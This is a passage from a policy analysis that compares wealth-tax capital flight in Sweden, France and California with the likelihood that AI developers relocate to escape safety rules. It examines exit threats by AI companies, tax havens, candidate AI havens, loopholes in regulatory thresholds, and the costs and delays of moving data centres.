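Money left Sweden on a much larger scale than people did. Sweden lifted its last currency controls in 1989, which made it easy to hold assets in Luxembourg or Switzerland while living in Stockholm. The bill that abolished the wealth tax, *Prop. 2007/08:26* (2007), cites a tax agency estimate that 500 billion kronor might be abroad. That was about a sixth of a year's GDP. A 1.5% tax on that sum would have raised 7.5 billion kronor a year, more than the 4.8 billion the wealth tax actually raised in 2006. Henrekson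 and Du Rietz describe the 500 billion as assets that Swedes had moved offshore illicitly, and add that Swedish billionaires living abroad owned at least another 500 billion.

An earlier Swedish finance ministry memo, *Promemoria om reformerad förmögenhetsskatt*, also concluded that the tax had probably helped drive many billions out of the country, but it proposed only to halve the rate on financial assets. Some opponents of repeal also accepted that capital had gone abroad, including Leander in *med anledning av prop. 2007/08:26 Slopad förmögenhetsskatt m.m*, a Green Party motion to reject most of the bill.

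The government also blamed the tax for a shortage of money for risky new businesses. It argued that exemptions and inconsistent valuations rewarded tax planning by the very rich, while rising house prices pulled ordinary homeowners into the tax. It hoped that repeal would lead fewer entrepreneurs to leave and that some might return. The main trade union confederation replied that these problems were exaggerated and that parliament should abolish the exemptions instead of the tax.

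A government commission had set out much the same choice in 2002, when it recommended taxing all important assets at a rate far below 1.5% or, if that was impossible, abolishing the tax. The Social Democrats did neither. Between 2001 and 2006, household wealth grew by about 60% while revenue from the tax fell from 8.4 billion kronor to 4.8 billion, so revenue per krona of wealth fell by about 64%. Henrekson and Du Rietz attribute this to avoidance, but the government had also raised the threshold considerably, which exempted many people who had not avoided the tax.

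Premise 2 is therefore partly right about Sweden. Capital flight was one of the main reasons for repeal, but much of it was money hidden abroad by people who stayed in Sweden. A safety rule might fail similarly if a developer stayed in the country but hid a training run. To prevent that, a government would need better inspection, and keeping the developer from leaving would not help.

### France: did the tax cost more than it raised?

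In 2018, France replaced its wealth tax with a tax on real estate. President Emmanuel Macron's government argued that taxing shares drove business owners abroad and deprived French companies of investment. The government kept taxing real estate because it cannot be moved.

To support the argument, Rexecode cites the almost 19,000 wealth taxpayers who left France between 1982 and the reform, about 550 a year. In an average year, those leaving made up 0.2% of wealth taxpayers but owned nearly 0.5% of the taxable wealth. The share leaving each year rose from about 0.15% between 2007 and 2011 to 0.35% in 2013 and 2014, after the government had raised taxes on both wealth and the income from it. If the earlier rate is a fair baseline, more than half of the departures in those two years were a response to the tax increases.

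From these departures, Rexecode calculates that the tax cost the state far more than it brought in:

| Source of the loss | Tax revenue lost each year |
|---|---|
| Taxes the emigrants would have paid | €2.5 billion |
| Taxes from companies that shrank after a shareholder left | €1.2 billion |
| Taxes from companies that French people founded abroad | about €5 billion |
| Total | about €9 billion |

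The wealth tax raised €4–5 billion a year in the 2000s and 2010s, at 2024 prices. On these figures, repealing it entirely would have reduced the deficit.

The calculation treats nearly every departure as a result of the tax. Rexecode concedes that some people may have had personal reasons, but infers from the jumps in departures after tax changes that most left because of tax. The jumps only show why departures increased in certain years, not why some people leave every year. After the reform, 0.18% of those who owed the new real estate tax still left annually, slightly more than the share of wealth taxpayers who left between 2007 and 2011. The two groups differ, and the new tax may also have driven some people out, but it is hard to believe that almost nobody would have left if France had had neither tax.

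The number of departures fell much more steeply than the rate, from about 1,000 a year to 200. Much of that drop happened because far fewer people owed the new tax, so fewer emigrants counted as wealth taxpayers.

If the wealth tax caused a third of the departures, as in Sweden, the first two losses in the table shrink from €3.7 billion to about €1.2 billion. Even if it caused all of them, those losses are still less than the tax raised in its last two decades. Rexecode's conclusion therefore depends on the €5 billion loss from companies founded abroad. That loss is the hardest to attribute to a wealth tax, because founders often aren't yet rich enough to owe one, and they may go to London or San Francisco for customers and investors.

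France may well have lost more than the CAE's estimates in the previous section suggest, since they did not cover companies that never started in France. But the evidence does not establish that capital flight made the tax lose money, and the government kept a smaller version of it anyway.

### California's Proposition 40

Proposition 40 is a recent test, and it would have taxed several owners of leading AI companies. The tax covered everything a billionaire owned worldwide, except certain assets such as directly held real estate and pensions. The rate would have risen gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, and it applied to the whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion. Someone worth $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million in April 2027, or could have spread the payments over five years for about $8 million more. Healthcare would have received 90% of the money,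 and education and food assistance the rest.

To limit avoidance, the measure covered anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, only 77 days after its backers filed it, and taxed their wealth as of 31 December 2026.

Six of California's 214 billionaires reportedly left in time (Munis, 2026, *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*). Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google and the investor Peter Thiel went to Miami, the car-loan magnate Don Hankey to Las Vegas, and Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, to Texas. The film director Steven Spielberg went to New York, and his representative said he had long planned the move to be closer to family. Others may have left without announcing it.

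These six made up less than 3% of the billionaires but would have owed about $27 billion, more than a quarter of the $100 billion that the measure's backers expected. Page and Brin alone would have owed about $25 billion. As in Norway, a few departures removed a lot of taxable wealth. But Google kept its headquarters and its AI researchers in California, so the state did not lose a frontier developer when Page and Brin left.

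The state might still have collected the tax from the six. Changing legal residence takes more than buying a house, and the measure's backers argued that nobody could have completed the change in 77 days. The Hoover Institution points out that billionaires certain of winning a dispute over residence would have had less reason to spend so heavily on defeating the measure.

Reports conflict about Mark Zuckerberg. In March, Munis wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly left after the January deadline. In May, *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* (Bove, 2026) listed him among people who said they had moved. But in November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that he had promised to stay in the state for eight years and had made a deal with Meta to help pay the tax without losing an ownership stake. Zuckerberg therefore belongs among those who stayed,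 because the later report is more specific and the promise would make little sense if he had already moved for good. A move after the deadline would not have avoided this tax anyway.

#### The rival revenue estimates

Economists disagreed about whether California would have gained. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, which Bove describes, found that the state's billionaires paid $4.1 billion in state income tax in the previous year. The lost income tax would take about 25 years to reach $100 billion if all of them left, and a century if a quarter of them did.

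The Hoover Institution expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion, partly because of the early departures, and to cost California at least $25 billion overall in the long run. Its economists treated the income tax of a departed billionaire as a loss that continues forever and grows every year. The value today of such a loss is

value today = first year's loss ÷ (interest rate − growth rate of the loss).

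Suppose a quarter of billionaires leave, taking about $1 billion a year in income tax with them. If the interest rate is two percentage points above the growth rate, the lost revenue is worth about $50 billion today. That is more than Hoover's estimate of what the tax would raise, but half of what its backers expected. If the gap is four points, the loss is about $25 billion and California gains on either estimate.

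The NBER comparison is simple but incomplete because it leaves out growth and interest. The Hoover estimate assumes that the state never replaces the income tax it loses, although new fortunes keep appearing. California had 239 billionaires in January and 253 in May, according to the NBER figures, which count more people than Munis does. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office predicted revenue of "tens of billions" and some loss of income tax, but stressed that its estimate was uncertain.

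#### Why the measure failed

Opponents raised roughly ten times as much money as supporters. Building a Better California, the main committee against the measure, raised more than $333 million. Brin gave over $100 million of that, which is less than 1% of the roughly $12 billion he would have owed. Someone facing such a bill can fund a campaign cheaply and also move.

Fear that the rich would leave also mattered, because California gets 40% to 50% of its income tax from the top 1% of earners. Governor Gavin Newsom warned that the tax would hurt the state's competitiveness. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which often side with Democrats, worried that the budget would suffer if many rich taxpayers left. Nobody can tell from the result how many voters these warnings persuaded and how many responded to the advertising.

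Although the tax failed, California will lose the income tax of those who left, unless they return. The state's four richest people have paid an average of 0.07% of their wealth a year in state income tax since 2019. At that rate, Page and Brin would together have paid about $350 million a year. A proposal can cause some people to leave even if it never becomes law, particularly when it sets a deadline before the vote. A safety rule based on sales to local customers would not give developers the same reason to leave.

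### Exit threats from AI companies

OpenAI made the best-known exit threat in AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for digital policy, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Within days Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

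The EU adopted the act in 2024, including duties for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI stayed, opened several offices in the EU, and in 2025 signed the code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. It did get part of what it wanted, since the final act does not treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. But OpenAI had lobbied officials for this in 2022, before the threat, so the threat probably contributed little. Altman was also talking about withdrawing a service, not moving the company. The section "Rules that apply wherever the developer is based" covers withdrawing a service.

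Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for severe risks and be able to shut it down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He was predicting what other people would do more than threatening that OpenAI would leave. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

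Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He may also have worried about companies leaving, but the message does not establish that. Since the bill never took effect, nobody had a reason to leave over it. A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which mostly requires disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

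The 2025 dispute was about charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could block its plan to give investors ordinary shares. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. The company said it had no plans to leave. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the plan proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and control of its charitable assets, and promised to remain in the state. Altman wrote afterwards that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave.

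The mere possibility of leaving may still have helped OpenAI, because a promise to stay has value only if the other side thinks the company might leave. But Bonta also obtained safety conditions, so the state did not simply give in.

Some developers have also asked for rules. Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In January 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure to protect minors who use chatbots. These requests don't show that the companies would accept an approval rule, because companies may prefer rules that they already follow and that burden their competitors more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes many state AI laws. Like Brin, Brockman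 spent money on politics, which is far easier than moving a company.

### When an empty threat works

A threat can change a government's decision even if the company would never carry it out, because officials don't know what moving would cost the company. Suppose that a safety rule would prevent harm worth $2 billion to a state, and that losing a certain developer would cost the state $10 billion. Officials who care only about these sums should drop the rule if

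chance that the developer leaves × $10 billion > $2 billion,

which means if they put the chance above 20%.

Complying would cost the developer $200 million and moving would cost it $1 billion, so it would stay. But the officials don't know how much moving would cost. If the developer threatens to leave in a press statement, and this raises their estimate of the chance of a move from 5% to 25%, they drop the rule and the developer saves $200 million.

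Even a small chance that a taxpayer or company will leave can deter a government from imposing a rule if the loss would be large compared with the rule's benefit. A state that depends on a few taxpayers or companies is therefore easy to threaten. Politics can make such threats more effective, because voters notice when a famous company leaves but rarely notice a disaster that a rule prevented.

Officials have reason to doubt a company's threat to leave if it has taken no steps to do so. A company that had leased offices abroad and begun moving its staff would be more convincing, as Page and Brin were when they left California. Officials can also ask what the company would gain by leaving. It would gain very little if the rule still applied afterwards, as Wiener argued Senate Bill 1047 would. And if the national government could block the move, the company may be unable to carry out its threat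 (see "Taxes and controls on leaving").

Successful threats also make the historical record harder to interpret. Governments are most likely to weaken or abandon the rules they expect companies to flee, so the rules that survive tend to be ones companies can tolerate. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in California under a disclosure law, but that is weak evidence that they would stay if the state could forbid them to train a model.

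## What tax havens attract, and what an AI haven would have to offer

According to premise 3, a developer that leaves to escape a safety rule will find a haven ready to take it, as taxpayers did. But tax havens mostly attract money. Huge sums arrive in their banks and company accounts, while the owners, employees and machines largely stay where they were.

### How tax havens work

Individuals use havens mainly to hide wealth. Suppose an investor owns $5 million in shares and bonds, which earn $200,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30%, the investor owes $60,000 a year. To avoid paying, the investor puts the shares and bonds in the name of a trust in the Cayman Islands. Unless the investor declares the trust or a bank reports it, the tax office at home doesn't know there is anything to tax.

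This is illegal but cheap. Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens* puts the cost of registering a Cayman trust at $500, plus $500 a year. Such fees add up for a small country, and the offshore sector supplied a third of the Cayman government's tax revenue in 2020.

The investor doesn't move, and neither do the companies whose shares the trust holds. Most of the 500 billion kronor that Swedes may have kept abroad in 2007 was wealth of this kind. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households keep the equivalent of about a tenth of the world's yearly GDP in havens. Much less of this wealth now escapes tax, because banks report their foreign clients (see "Agreements between governments that reduced flight").

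Companies use havens mainly for profit shifting, which means booking profits in a country where they produce little. Much of it is legal. Imagine a software company that earns $100 million a year from customers in country A and pays $60 million in wages there. Country A taxes its $40 million profit at 25%. The company opens an affiliate in a haven, H, which taxes profits at 10%. It moves a few jobs there and transfers its software rights to the affiliate, which charges the parent company $36 million a year to use the software.

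| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages paid in A | 60 | 56 |
| Wages paid in H | 0 | 4 |
| Licence fee paid from A to H | 0 | 36 |
| Profit in A | 40 | 8 |
| Profit in H | 0 | 32 |
| Tax paid in A | 10 | 2 |
| Tax paid in H | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total tax | 10 | 5.2 |

The company saves $4.8 million a year, A loses $8 million and H gains $3.2 million, although 93% of the payroll is still in A. Tax law normally requires the affiliate to charge what an unrelated company would charge. But nobody else sells the same software, so A's tax office will struggle to prove that the $36 million charge is too high.

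### How much profit multinationals shift

The affiliate in H makes $8 of profit for every dollar it pays in wages. That is also the ratio for foreign companies in Ireland, according to Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*. Local companies in havens make only 30 to 40 cents. In high-tax countries, foreign companies are slightly less profitable than local ones, so foreign ownership alone doesn't explain the difference. Tørsløv and colleagues therefore treat most of the excess profit in havens as shifted. In simplified form,

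shifted profit = foreign companies' profit − (local companies' profit per dollar of wages × foreign companies' wages).

If local companies in H make 35 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the affiliate's shifted profit is 32 − (0.35 × 4) = $30.6 million.

By this method, multinationals worldwide shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015, or about $616 billion. American multinationals shifted more than half of theirs, and the others about a quarter. Without profit shifting, companies would have reported about 20% more profit in the EU's high-tax countries and 10% more in the United States. The EU Tax Observatory's report updated the worldwide total to about $1 trillion for 2022, nearly the same share at 35%.

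The main criticism of the method is that it treats all otherwise unexplained profit as shifted. Foreign companies in Ireland make a lot of medicines and software, and would probably earn more per employee than local shops and builders even if taxes were the same everywhere. Tørsløv and colleagues checked for such differences where the data allowed, and concluded that machinery and other capital could explain at most 10% of the excess. Patents and software are harder to account for, because researchers in several countries may have contributed to them and nobody can say exactly where the profit arose.

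Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson, two accounting researchers, also found that American statistics can count the same profit twice when one foreign affiliate owns another. This double counting should affect Tørsløv and colleagues' estimates less than those of some earlier studies, because they measure profit from a company's own operations, which excludes dividends from other affiliates. Their figure of $143 billion shifted out of the United States in 2015 is also close to the $158 billion that Guvenen and colleagues calculated for American multinationals alone.

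The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to an earlier version of the study that put the share at 40%. It argued that the researchers had confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue states. That objection, if correct, affects how much blame the companies deserve, but the profits could still have moved on the scale the study describes.

### Why people move paper before they move themselves

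People respond to taxes roughly in order of how easy each response is, according to *Tax Systems* (Slemrod 2002), a review of research on American tax changes. They most readily change the timing of a transaction, such as by moving a contract from January to December, which costs almost nothing. Next come changes in accounting and legal form, including profit shifting. Changing a company's legal form takes a lawyer and some months. Work, saving and investment change least, and moving a factory can be very expensive.

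The American tax reform of 1986, for example, cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% over two years, and high earners then reported far more income. Most of the increase came from changes in the timing of income and from income previously reported as company profits. Very little came from people working more.

Havens do attract some real activity. *Do Tax Havens Flourish?* (Hines, 2004) found that the major havens produced 2.3% of world GDP but had 5.7% of the foreign jobs at American companies and 8.4% of their foreign buildings and equipment. Those shares are well above what the size of the havens' economies would predict, but far below the share of foreign profits that American companies shift to havens, which is more than half. The job and profit figures come from different years and different lists of countries, but those differences could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

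Companies sometimes make real investments in a place so that they can shift income there on paper. For many years, neither Puerto Rico nor the federal government effectively taxed the Puerto Rican affiliates of American companies. Slemrod reports that these companies invested there mainly because it helped them shift income from the mainland. The factories were real, but they would have been much less attractive without that advantage.

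Easy paper moves can also make real moves less likely. If the software company in the example can halve its tax bill with a licence fee, it has less reason to move its 56 million dollars' worth of jobs. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) provides some evidence that companies behave this way, citing research in which nearby havens increased business activity in high-tax countries. A government that closes every loophole in a safety rule may therefore lead some developers to consider a real move. However, Slemrod points out that governments have much more control over avoidance than over decisions about work and investment, because they can change the law and check compliance.

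### Which countries become tax havens

About 15% of countries are tax havens. They tend to be islands or coastal countries, richer than average and with fewer than a million people. Small countries lose little revenue by cutting their tax rates. If a country's companies make $1 billion in profit, cutting the rate from 20% to 5% costs the government $150 million. If the lower rate attracts $30 billion in foreign profits, the government collects $1.5 billion from them. A country whose companies make $1 trillion would lose $150 billion and could never attract enough foreign profits to make up for it.

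Havens are also unusually well governed. Dharmapala and Hines combined measures of political stability, the rule of law, corruption, effective administration and citizens' political voice into a single measure of governance. They estimated that a typical country with under a million people has a 26% likelihood of being a haven if it is governed as well as Brazil, and 61% if it is governed as well as Portugal. The link remained when they accounted for income, location, legal tradition and natural resources, but a comparison between countries cannot prove that good government is the cause.

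A likely reason is that badly governed countries have little to gain from offering low taxes. Low taxes attract much more American investment to well-governed countries than to badly governed ones. A company gains little from a 5% tax rate if the next government might confiscate its assets.

### What an AI haven would need

*AI Regulation Haven* (2026), an entry in the glossary of the technology research institute Envisioning, defines a haven as a place that adopts minimal AI rules to attract developers. Any parliament can adopt such rules, but a frontier developer would need much more from a place to continue its work there.

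An AI haven would need a lot of electricity. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt. One running all year would use almost 9 terawatt-hours, more than the annual consumption of Luxembourg, one of Europe's leading tax havens. Dharmapala and Hines found that tax havens have much smaller deposits of oil, gas, coal and metals than other countries. The typical tax haven, which can host thousands of companies in a few office buildings, could not power one frontier training run.

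An AI haven would also need chips. Most of the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government can refuse permission to export them (see "Taxes and controls on leaving"). A tax haven needs no comparable equipment from the countries whose taxes it undercuts.

Legal stability would matter even more to an AI developer than it does to someone avoiding taxes. A trust can move to another island within weeks if the law changes, but a gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars and stays where it is. The developer would have to trust the host not to seize the machines, tax them heavily or, after the next election, adopt the safety rule the developer had left to avoid. It would also have to trust the host not to copy its model weights, and to protect the weights from foreign spies and the data centre from attack.

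Finally, larger states would have to tolerate the haven. They have put up with tax havens partly because their own companies benefit. About half of the profits that Tørsløv and colleagues traced to havens belonged to companies with American parents. When rich countries applied pressure, most havens gave way. By 2004, 33 jurisdictions had promised the OECD more transparency, and only five were still refusing.

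Larger states would probably tolerate an AI haven less than a tax haven if they considered what its customers were doing dangerous. Envisioning points out that the host would keep the income while other countries bore most of the harm, since people everywhere use the models. A country of 10 million has about 0.1% of the world's population, so it would suffer about a thousandth of any harm that fell evenly on everyone. That gives a small country a reason to offer weak rules and other countries a reason to stop it.

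### Who is offering what

Several governments courted AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Most offered electricity, money and quick permits, which would have appealed to developers whether or not they faced safety rules at home.

In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The United States had no binding federal AI safety rules when OpenAI agreed to join the project, so OpenAI's decision is poor evidence of flight from regulation. The Emirates have energy, capital and a government that can build quickly, but they rely on American chips. When the US Commerce Department approved a large shipment in November 2025, it attached conditions on security and reporting. It could add a condition that developers there follow American safety rules.

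Saudi Arabia's offer sounds more like a haven's. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes a proposal for three kinds of data centre and for "data embassies", where a foreign entity's data and services would remain under foreign law. A guest country alone would operate the "private hubs", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

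Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies would keep most developers under the laws that a haven would let them escape. Bird & Bird's *KSA* explains that data in these centres would be subject to the law of its country of origin, so an American company's data would stay under American law. A developer might gain by first registering in a country with weak rules and then bringing that country's law to a Saudi data centre, but only if the Saudi government accepted that country as a guest. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* questions how practical data embassies would be. The draft has not become law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that, despite its name, the draft contained no framework for regulating AI.

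Singapore most resembles a successful tax haven because it is small, rich and very well governed. Its guidance on AI safety is largely voluntary. But it has so little spare land and power that it stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Its 2024 plan provided for at least 300 more megawatts, less than a third of what one of the largest AI data centres uses. A developer could easily put its head office in Singapore, but would have to train its models elsewhere.

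#### Argentina's promise of no regulation

Argentina has been the most open about offering weak rules. In June 2026, President Javier Milei promised in the Financial Times to keep AI "unregulated" and said he wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, 2026). He also proposed "non-human corporations", companies run by AI agents or robots.

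The government quickly narrowed that second proposal. The original bill already required a human representative for some acts and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's initial obligations (The Next Web, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). In August, after criticism, the government agreed that a person or an ordinary company must always be responsible for such a business (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). In any case, a developer that wants to train a dangerous model would gain little from a company without human directors.

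Argentina's offer of low taxes is a separate bill, called Súper RIGI, for investments of at least $1 billion in new industries. It would cut income tax to 15% and exempt imports and exports from duties from the first day, and it contains no environmental requirements, according to Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026). The lower house approved it in June by 130 votes to 106 (Buenos Aires Times' *Milei's 'Super RIGI' investment bill approved by lower house* (2026)). M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reports that, in the Senate, provincial governors demanded that large data centres generate their own electricity so that households would not run short of power. The bill cleared committee in November and could reach a final debate from December.

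Argentina can promise weak rules and low taxes, but a developer might have to bring its own power station. It would also have to trust the promise to outlast Milei's term, which ends in December 2027. Lenders are wary of Argentina, and on the day the committee result appeared they wanted about 10.7 percentage points more interest on its government debt than on American debt. *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI* (Premici, 2026) describes the bill as part of Argentina's alignment with American plans for AI supply chains. A government that wants to join those supply chains is unlikely to shelter a company that Washington has ordered to stop training.

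Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for AI than for taxes. Places with electricity and money are easy to find, but the main candidates for an AI haven depend on American chips or goodwill. If the EU or a single American state adopted a strict rule, developers would already have a well-equipped haven in American states without that rule. A strict federal rule would leave them with far worse options.

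### Paper moves by AI companies

If Slemrod's ordering holds for safety rules, developers will try changing dates, legal forms and definitions long before they ship chips to another continent. According to United Nations University's article on governance arbitrage, large technology companies can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems, while startups often cannot. Frontier developers are therefore well placed to use any gap a legislature leaves.

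The easiest response to a new rule is to act before it takes effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. A developer could gain two years by releasing a model slightly early, without making it any less risky. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify for the extra time. The duties are fairly light, though, and a developer facing a ban on new training runs would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

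Reincorporating elsewhere does not move the danger, and it helps a developer avoid only the rules that depend on where it is registered. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both are Delaware corporations.

Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it adds together the revenue of affiliated companies. Otherwise, a developer with $800 million could escape those duties by splitting into two companies with $400 million each, without changing anything about its models.

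Splitting a company is more dangerous when a rule relies on liability. Suppose a developer trains its riskiest models in a subsidiary with assets of $50 million, and one of them causes $2 billion of damage. Courts rarely hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's debts, so the victims might recover just $50 million. The developer would have less reason to be careful than before the split. A government can counter this by making the parent liable or by requiring insurance.

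Developers can also avoid a law by keeping training just below its threshold for computing power. Senate Bill 53 covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that stops at 0.99 × 10^26 avoids the law with a model about as capable as one just above the line. Stopping there may reduce the danger if the developer would otherwise have used ten times as much computing power, because the resulting model is much smaller, but it changes almost nothing if the developer would have used only slightly more.

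A developer might also try to split the training, using 0.6 × 10^26 operations to build a model and the same amount again to improve it. Neither stage would exceed the limit, although the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 53 counts both stages when the same developer carries them out, but it is less clear whether it does so when an unrelated company carries out the second. Better training methods also let developers achieve the same capabilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold can stop covering dangerous models even if nobody tries to avoid it.

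Approval rules that apply only to a model's release leave another gap, because a developer can keep the model and use it internally. Customers then can't misuse it, but someone could still steal the weights, or the model could cause harm while working inside the company. To deal with those risks, a government has to regulate training and internal use as well, and a developer that wanted to escape such a rule would have to move its computers.

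## How far compute can move

According to premise 4, AI developers are at least as mobile as rich taxpayers. Whether they are depends partly on how easily they can move their compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house and power them. A developer could ship its existing machines abroad, which would be slow and expensive. It could also leave them behind and build or rent others in a new country, as many companies already do for reasons unrelated to safety rules.

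### The parts of a data centre

In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt its servers can draw. Of that, $30 billion buys IT hardware, mostly chips, and $14 billion buys everything else. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a higher Bank of America estimate of the hardware share, 80%.

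| Part | Share of cost | Can a developer take it along? | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and the network between them | 70–80% | Yes | About 5 months to install in a finished building |
| Generators and turbines | About 6% | Often | Years for large gas turbines |
| Transformers | About 5% | With difficulty, because makers build large ones to order | 2 to 5 years in North America |
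| Land, building and cooling | Most of the rest | Mostly not | Under 2 years at the largest sites |
| Grid connection | Part of the rest | No | Up to 7 years in the busiest area |

The shares for generators and transformers come from an analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, described in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

The chips are the most valuable part of a data centre and the easiest to ship, but there are a lot of them. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt site would hold about 500,000 chips, in some 7,000 cabinets of 72 chips each. Redwood Research points out that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions.

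Chips also cost money while they sit in crates. Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a gigawatt data centre by spreading the price of each part over its working life and adding the return investors expect. For servers and network equipment, this comes to 24% of the purchase price a year. So $30 billion of hardware costs about $7.2 billion a year, or $600 million a month, whether or not it is used.

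When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the building, installing the cabinets and connecting the network before operations start. If reinstalling the chips abroad took that long, the idle hardware would cost the developer about $3 billion. That is 7% of the cost of the whole site, not counting shipping or a new building.

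### How long it takes to build somewhere else

The developer also needs a building with a power supply to house the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated how long a large operator takes to get the first chips running in each of ten countries, counting from when a project has its main permits and has arranged its power. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain took 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year.

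Individual projects vary much more than these averages. OpenAI got the first phase of Abilene running in 13 months, whereas Colt opened a smaller data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The very largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A developer that moved to escape a safety rule would face the same delays as anyone else building a data centre, and electricity usually causes the longest ones. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for power, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Large transformers took about a year to arrive before the Covid-19 pandemic. In North America they now take more than two years on average, and sometimes five. Some developers generate their own power instead, as Elon Musk's company xAI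 did in Memphis with rented gas generators on trailers. But IFP's *Special Compute Zones* notes that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also calculated what delay costs. They modelled a 100-megawatt US data centre, worth about $10 billion to its owner over its lifetime after all costs, and changed one condition at a time.

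| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

Delay is expensive because the chips could have been earning nearly $200 million a month. Electricity matters less than people often assume. Under Epoch AI's cost assumptions, a gigawatt site spends about $600 million a year on electricity, or 7% of its $8.5 billion total yearly cost.

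These figures give a rough idea of how costly a safety rule would have to be before a developer built abroad to avoid it. A developer that chose Germany over the United States would be delayed by 18 months, losing about $877 million per 100 megawatts, or nearly $9 billion for a gigawatt if the loss grows in proportion. A rule that required a few dozen extra staff and some published documents would cost far less than that, though one that stopped a training run could cost more.

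Building in the Emirates, by contrast, involves no such sacrifice. In the model, a data centre there is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, so even a rule that cost developers little could in theory lead them to build there instead. However, the estimate leaves out the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised the cost of building and insurance, a data centre in the Emirates would be worth 7.8% less than an American one.

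All of these estimates rely on public data and debatable assumptions, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. They are also for a site much smaller than those that now train frontier models. The ranking of countries by speed is probably more reliable than any of the sums.

### Where the machines are now

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The

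 report traces chips through customs records and adds those that China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was higher, at 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

In an older count by Epoch AI, which covered large chip clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. The two counts cover different things, so the lower figure for China in the newer count doesn't necessarily mean that its share has fallen.

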